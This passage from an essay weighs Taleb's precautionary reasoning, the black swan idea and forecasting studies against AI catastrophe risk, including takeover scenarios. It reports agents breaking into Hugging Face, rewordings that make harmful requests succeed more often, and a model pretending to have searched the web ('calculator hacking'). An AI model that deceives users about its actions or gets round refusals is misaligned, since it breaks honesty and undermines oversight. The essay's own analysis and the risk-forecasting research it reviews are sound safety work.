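Walker put the question to Taleb in an interview published on September 20, 2024. Taleb said he had problems with discussing AI in terms of precaution. He said robots could not climb stairs and called the idea of a robot colony taking over the world a stretch of the imagination. He also argued that people can shut down a computer so that it no longer affects them. He found it strange that people who had failed to understand the threat from genetically modified crops were now obsessing over AI.

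Walker objected that robotics would be a much smaller obstacle once AI could automate AI research and make itself smarter. Taleb answered, "Okay, then let's see if it can do that." He said that people should worry and impose constraints if it could, but that they could not constrain research ahead of time. He had just made the same distinction about modified crops, saying he opposes releasing them into nature but not studying them. Near the end of the interview, he asked to be told "once AI starts multiplying."

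These answers are hard to reconcile with the 2014 paper, which starts with the question of how far harm could spread. Software spreads very easily, and a developer who has published a model cannot recall the copies. In this respect AI looks more like a modified crop than like a reactor in California. Shutting down a computer helps if its owner notices the problem in time and the program isn't running anywhere else. The line between research and deployment is also less clear for AI than for plants. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still being tested.

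In *The Precautionary Principle*, Taleb and his co-authors also warned about waiting, because evidence of ruin will by definition come too late to avoid it. Taleb could reply that he proposes to wait for evidence of a capability, not for the disaster itself. That would fit his motto, "If you must panic, panic early" (tim.blog, 2023), and his behaviour in January 2020, when he and Bar-Yam wrote a memo about the new coronavirus after seeing what was happening in China. But this approach works only if enough time passes between the first sign and the irreversible harm. Epidemiologists can estimate how fast an infection spreads, but nobody has comparable figures for an AI that improves itself.

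AI already does some of the work of AI research, including part of METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. In *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, Häggström (2026) recommends technical studies by Eth and Davidson (2025) and by Chan and colleagues (2026) on whether such work could build on itself until it produced superintelligence. He describes the studies as partly speculative but empirically grounded. Taleb's condition for worrying is therefore at least partly met, though he did not say how much automation would be enough.

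Taleb's better defence is that precaution requires a genuine risk, and that he sees none here. But the paper gives no test for telling a genuine risk from an imagined one. Taleb and his co-authors consider the objection that their logic would have people guard against the Loch Ness monster, since nobody has proved that it doesn't exist. They answer that the monster could hurt people only at Loch Ness. That answer doesn't cover an imaginary danger that could reach everybody. Taleb thinks AI takeover is a danger of this kind, and Ropeik thinks the same of ruin by modified crops.

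Read, one of Taleb's co-authors, sees AI quite differently. In *What is to be done?*, he agrees that genuine machine superintelligence is very doubtful, but speaks of the "insanity" of leaving AI largely unregulated. He fears that "Stupid AI" could destroy or greatly diminish humanity by making accidental nuclear war, dangerous synthetic biology and financial collapse more likely. None of these dangers requires a machine that acts on its own, so Taleb's remarks about robots and off switches don't address them.

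### Taleb's warnings about AI shares

Taleb's repeated warnings about AI since the interview have been about AI companies' share prices. After the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, or $589 billion, in one day in January 2025, he said that later falls could be two or three times as large (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 he called the rally in AI shares fragile and warned of bankruptcies among software companies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*. That October he told Bloomberg Television that investors were naive to expect quick profits from AI, because the pioneers of earlier technology booms had almost always ended up with nothing (InternetUA, *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ*, 2026, in Ukrainian).

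These are warnings about market tail risk. A crash would hurt many people, but an economy can recover from one, so it is not ruin in the sense of the 2014 paper. The OECD's *Nassim Taleb Warns of Potential Market Crash and Bankruptcies* (2026) also classifies the possible harms as economic. A collapse in AI shares would not show that the technology was weak, since Taleb says pioneers go bankrupt even in booms whose technology succeeds. Taleb also has an interest in the subject because he advises Universa Investments, a fund that sells protection against crashes.

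Taleb's lecture to the Ron Paul Institute, *The World in Which We Live* (2025), covers debt, geopolitics and the spread of viruses through a connected world. Its only remark about AI is that AI makes social media harder to manipulate.

### Whether ignorance favours going ahead

Taleb and his co-authors argue that doubt about a model should make people more careful, because more uncertainty means a fatter tail and a higher chance of ruin. The economist Tyler Cowen drew nearly the opposite lesson about AI in a 2023 post on his blog, *Marginal Revolution*. He wrote that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would change when they were first used, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI. He accepted that extinction is a distant possibility, but said the same is true of every other future anyone might imagine, so that alone should not carry much weight. Cowen concluded that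 society should go ahead with AI.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He asked readers to imagine a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but few people would find that reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want would not make the chance of an attack 1 percent, because there is no reason to assume that everything on the list is equally likely.

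Cowen could point out that no past invention has wiped out humanity. Alexander counters that more intelligent species have repeatedly replaced their predecessors. Humanity's survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, for the same reason as the winning streak of Yudkowsky's investor. If a hundred major inventions had each carried a 1 percent chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving them all.

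Alexander makes a similar mistake to the one he criticizes when he writes that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent probability. Splitting the future into "extinction" and "no extinction" and giving each half is as arbitrary as splitting it into a hundred scenarios and giving each a hundredth. His own estimate of 33 percent rests on particular arguments about AI, which have to be judged on their own merits.

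He also doesn't address what is probably Cowen's best point. Destroying is easier than creating, so stories of destruction are easier to tell, and people who argue about the future for long enough tend to talk themselves into pessimism. This is a sensible reason to discount a long chain of arguments for doom, but it can't justify going ahead with AI, because someone who can't foresee the disasters can't foresee the benefits either.

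Cowen and Alexander both accept that the future of AI is very uncertain, but they disagree about what to assume in the meantime. Cowen takes earlier technologies as his guide and would go ahead with AI unless someone shows that it poses a special danger. Alexander denies that a machine more intelligent than its makers is comparable to fire or the printing press, so he sees no reason to start from a low estimate of the danger.

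### The wheel and the atom

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi goes further than Cowen. In a video clip for the Institute for Future Studies in Stockholm, which Häggström transcribes, she says there is no rational basis for concern that AI will become smarter than people. The usual prediction relies on machines that build smarter machines, but she argues that nobody can say exactly what operations those machines would have to carry out, because nobody knows how to build a smarter-than-human machine. She reasons that anyone who knew how would already have done it.

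Häggström, who works at the same institute as Hattiangadi, noticed that Hattiangadi's argument closely resembles a passage in *The Black Swan*. Taleb imagines a Stone Age thinker whom the chief tribal planner asks for a forecast. The forecast must include the wheel or it will miss most of what matters. But anyone who can predict the wheel in enough detail already knows what it looks like, and therefore how to build it. Häggström likes the passage and has quoted it several times. He reads it as advice to be humble about forecasts, whereas Hattiangadi uses the same idea to dismiss a possibility altogether.

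Häggström's main objection to Hattiangadi's argument is that it applies to every technology that doesn't exist yet. Economists who forecast growth assume there will be new inventions, even though they can't specify them. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Häggström argues that, by Hattiangadi's standard, Rutherford was justified, and the letter about atomic weapons that Szilard and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939 had no rational basis, because nobody had built such a weapon.

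The 1939 example is less damaging to Hattiangadi than the 1933 one, because physicists had discovered fission by then and the letter could describe a known process. A defender of Hattiangadi could say that no comparable process is known for self-improving AI. Häggström has also picked a case in which the sceptic was wrong, and plenty of predicted technologies never arrived. A single case can refute the claim that worrying about an unspecified technology is always irrational, but it doesn't show that smarter-than-human AI is likely.

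The two disagree about whether a fear is rational only if someone can fully describe the mechanism. AI is a poor example for Hattiangadi's side. Developers don't write out the operations by which a language model answers a question. They train the model on examples, then try with limited success to find out how it works. So they have already built machines with abilities that nobody could have specified in advance.

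## The view that rare AI disasters can be forecast and that the black swan idea misleads

Most people in the dispute over precaution accept that nobody can foresee much about AI. Other critics think people can foresee more than that. Some object to the black swan concept itself, and others have tried to quantify the risk of rare AI disasters.

### Objections to the concept

An event counts as a black swan only if it surprised somebody, so almost any disaster qualifies after the fact. The theory also gains credibility from bad news without losing any from good news. G. L. Musgrave recalled in a 2009 review of Taleb's book thinking that it would get little attention if markets stayed steady, and that people would call Taleb a genius if markets collapsed. The mathematics archive MacTutor quotes the review in *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan*.

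Musgrave also defended the book, pointing out that Taleb refuses to list coming black swans and so never claimed to have predicted the crash. That defence is fair, but if the term only describes what somebody failed to expect, then calling an AI takeover a black swan gives no indication of how likely one is. The testable part of the theory is its claim about fat tails, which people can check against data on markets or wars.

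In 2007 *The American Statistician* ran several articles on Taleb's book. Taleb had written that the largest losses in Las Vegas had nothing to do with gambling, and that one came from the kidnapping of a casino owner's daughter. One reviewer, R. Lund, asked what the statistician was supposed to be modelling. Leaving out kidnapping doesn't make a model of roulette wrong, though a casino owner who relies on that model alone may still go bankrupt. The journal's editors, Westfall and Hilbe, accused Taleb of judging all statisticians by a small and biased sample, which is the mistake his swan story warns against.

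Taleb replied in the same issue that he criticizes statistics only in a narrow but consequential set of circumstances, and that statistics has been astonishingly successful elsewhere. This limit makes his claim easier to defend, but anyone applying his position to AI has to show that AI falls within those circumstances.

The term "black swan" can also give people an excuse for ignoring warnings, as the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell complained in 2012. COVID-19 is a good example. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) call the pandemic only a "grayish" swan, because microbiology textbooks had warned of such an event 20 years earlier. Taleb would agree, since he says much the same about the banking collapse. The complaint is about how people use the term, but an organisation that has just failed has an obvious motive to use it that way.

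An AI catastrophe may not be a black swan. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s, and people have described machines escaping human control ever since. For anyone who knows this literature, such a disaster is at most a grey swan. But knowing the general kind of disaster doesn't help an engineer much, as Ajeya Cotra's mistakes about the Hugging Face attack show. Whether an event counts as foreseen depends on how detailed the earlier description has to be.

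### Surprise in a world that has not changed

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Black Swan Hypothesis* that black swans can occur even in a perfectly stable world, though people often blame them on a changing one. They define this kind of black swan as a combination of a situation and an action that people wrongly think can't happen. It has a small chance of happening, and people also overestimate how good its result would be.

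Taleb's turkey is nearly a perfect case, because the farmer's plans never changed. Lee and colleagues use the example of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt within 72 hours in 2008. They argue that only investors' perception of the bank changed in that time, while an official measure of its capacity to absorb losses stayed at 11.7 percent. Lehman is a weaker example than the turkey, because a bank survives only as long as others will lend to it, so its real situation changes when lenders lose confidence.

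Jin and Lee's mathematics suggests that misperception matters more in complicated settings. If a decision has only one step, the distortions of probability and value they model don't change the best choice, but their proof shows that longer decisions can go wrong. If they are right, some black swans are avoidable, because people could correct their beliefs before anything happens, and better forecasting is an obvious way to try.

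### Taleb's quarrel with Tetlock

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has spent decades testing whether people can forecast. US intelligence agencies sponsored tournaments in which participants gave probabilities on questions such as whether the Assad regime would fall in 2013. Tetlock's team won by finding and training unusually accurate participants, known as superforecasters. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the team's scores were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of its competitors, including a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

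Taleb and his co-authors called this research a "masquerade" in a 2022 paper. They objected to using tournaments to study extreme events and instead recommended extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest observations. A binary forecast gives the probability of an event but not its size.

Suppose a market's daily movements follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard fat-tailed curve, scaled to have the same variance as a Gaussian.

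| | Gaussian | Fat-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| Days within one standard deviation | 68% | 82% |
| Days beyond five standard deviations | 0.00006% | 0.3% |
| Average size of movements beyond five | 5.2 | 7.6 |

Someone who forecasts each day whether the market will stay within one standard deviation, and always gives the correct probability, has a Brier score of about 0.15 in the fat-tailed market and 0.22 in the Gaussian one (lower is better). Yet the fat-tailed market is more likely to bankrupt a trader, because movements beyond five standard deviations come about once every 300 days there, instead of once every 4,800 years.

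Tetlock and colleagues reply that they never set out to measure tails. Their sponsors wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, so the tournaments used events with a likelihood of roughly 10 to 90 percent. They compare Taleb's complaint to dismissing a 30 percent improvement in human eyesight because people still can't see predators miles away. Tetlock and Taleb had tried to reconcile the two approaches in a joint 2013 paper.

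Tetlock and colleagues also argue that precaution needs probabilities. Taleb and his co-authors admit that some claims of risk are frivolous and say they reserve precaution for systemic dangers, but someone still has to decide which fears qualify. Otherwise, Tetlock and colleagues say, a vocal group with a frightening story could veto anything, including the Large Hadron Collider.

To show how the programmes fit together, they separate a forecaster's skill from the choice of when to sound the alarm. In their illustration, a superforecaster who catches half of all real threats raises a false alarm in 16 percent of harmless cases, while an ordinary forecaster does so in 31 percent. If both must catch 99 percent of threats, their false alarm rates rise to 90 and 96 percent. Better forecasting thus helps much less when someone refuses to miss any threat, which is roughly Taleb's attitude to ruin.

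The value of forecasting rare disasters depends on the budget for preparing for them. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent president would have done differently in 2019 on learning that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 was 10 percent rather than 1 percent. A follower of Taleb could say that preparing was right even at 1 percent, but governments can't prepare fully for every threat. A country choosing between vaccines and flood defences needs some idea of which danger is greater.

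Tetlock and colleagues concede that their forecasting methods may stop working once events are rare enough, and that nobody knows how rare that is. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) go further in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, saying that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

Taleb's complaint about size has little force against forecasts of extinction, because humanity either goes extinct or it doesn't, and the number of deaths is capped at everyone alive. It has more force against forecasts of smaller AI catastrophes, which could kill a thousand people or a billion. But an error in the probability of extinction still matters enormously because the stake is so large. If the estimate is 100 times too low, so is the expected loss, and there is hardly any evidence to base the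 estimate on.

### The existential risk tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast existential risks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Participants made forecasts, exchanged arguments and revised their numbers in several stages, with rewards for both accuracy and persuasion. Because nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, the organisers rewarded participants on long-range questions for predicting one another's forecasts.

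Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. A quarter of the experts put it at 0.25 percent or below, and another quarter at 12 percent or above. In four months of discussion, neither group materially changed the other's views.

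With about 8 billion people alive, the two medians correspond to roughly 30 million and 240 million expected deaths. Either figure would justify heavy spending on prevention. The difference between them matters more when judging drastic measures such as halting AI development, whose costs could also be enormous.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored these short-term forecasts and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall. The forecasts were weaker on AI. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given the AI advances that took place an average probability of only 9.7 percent, while experts had given them 24.6 percent.

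This looks bad for the superforecasters, but the average covers only events that happened. Someone who correctly gives each of 50 possible advances a 10 percent chance will see about five of them happen, and their average forecast for those five will be only 10 percent. The result is still a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress. It doesn't show that their extinction estimate is too low, because a person can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

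Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, told 80,000 Hours in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." The numbers could be too high or too low.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to derive the probability from a trusted theory, but nobody has one for AI. The third is personal judgement, which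 they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

They contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and they use physics to estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. People have no similar record of smaller events from which to estimate the probability of extinction by AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record doesn't show that a forecaster estimates rare risks accurately. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent. The second could be exaggerating one-in-a-million risks by a factor of 10,000. The two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million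 forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster scored better.

Those figures depend heavily on the set-up. Only one question in a hundred concerns an event rare enough for the two forecasters to disagree, and giving them different questions adds noise. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1 percent, roughly a thousand would be enough under the logarithmic rule. Testing forecasters on rare events is therefore much more practical than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But skill at forecasting coups may not carry over to forecasting extinction, and asking more questions about coups won't show whether it does.

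The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, which a reader made in a comment under the essay, is that uncertainty is as much a reason not to assume the risk is low as not to assume it is high. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast. They also want policies that would be helpful even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. A government that refuses to use any probability estimate still has to decide how much to spend and what to allow, and those decisions will fit some probabilities better than others.

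Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the two errors aren't politically equal. They hold that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so whoever wants restrictions must justify the probabilities behind them. This is nearly the reverse of Taleb's rule about the burden of proof. More accurate forecasting can't settle this disagreement, because it is about who should have to supply the evidence.

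### Extrapolating from small tests

For some less dramatic failures, AI researchers have evidence closer to the astronomers'. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at the AI company Anthropic for predicting failures that a small test would miss.

They first ask how often a given query would produce the bad behaviour if sent repeatedly. Even a query the model almost always refuses may produce it once in a million tries. They then measure how quickly the risk rises towards the extreme among the riskiest queries in the test.

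Suppose the riskiest 1 percent of queries succeed at least once in 10⁶ tries, and the riskiest 0.1 percent at least once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The researchers assume that it falls by another third with every further factor of ten, to about 2.7 for the riskiest 0.01 percent and 1.8 for the riskiest 0.001 percent. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is then about one success in 60 tries, although no query in the test came close to that rate. In practice, the researchers fit the line to the ten riskiest queries.

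They tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes they tried, 72 percent were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests that a minority of the forecasts missed badly. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries and not just the riskiest, underestimated it 72 percent of the time.

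Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand, and they assumed that users would send the same kinds of queries as the testers. The second assumption is risky. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that innocently rewording a harmful request could raise its chance of success by several orders of magnitude. They also reduced the number of samples needed to measure rare failures. They sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where bad answers are common, and then correct for how much less likely the original model is to give each answer. This lets them estimate a one-in-10,000 probability from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling has a 95 percent chance of missing such an event in 500 tries.

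Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, come closer to what Taleb asks for, because they estimate how likely each level of severity is. They estimate the chance of extreme behavior in stages. If a tenth of prompts pass a first level, a tenth of those pass a second and a tenth of those pass a third, the chance of passing all three is 1 in 1,000. So far they have tested only for overlong or repetitive answers. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the results don't estimate how often users would see such answers.

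All three methods require somebody to say in advance what counts as bad. In one test, Anthropic checked for instructions on making chlorine gas by looking for the word "bleach" in the answer. Nobody can write a check for a behaviour that nobody has imagined, so these methods can quantify known dangers but can't discover new ones.

OpenAI has tried to get round this problem by having a new model write the next reply in real conversations with an older model (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). An automated auditor then looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, while other programs count the familiar ones. The resulting forecasts of how often each kind would occur after release were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous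 model's rates would stay the same, though they were more accurate for most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

The auditor did find one new behaviour, "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web. This is modest evidence, because the researchers already knew about the behaviour when they ran the audit, and it was fairly common. They later predicted that GPT-5.4 would do it in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

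The ChatGPT simulations also regenerate only one reply at a time, so they could not have shown hundreds of agents organising themselves on a message board. Like other tests, they can miss failures too rare to appear in the sample. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but warn that even this could miss a danger from a new ability, because users of the older model may never have asked for anything that would bring it out.
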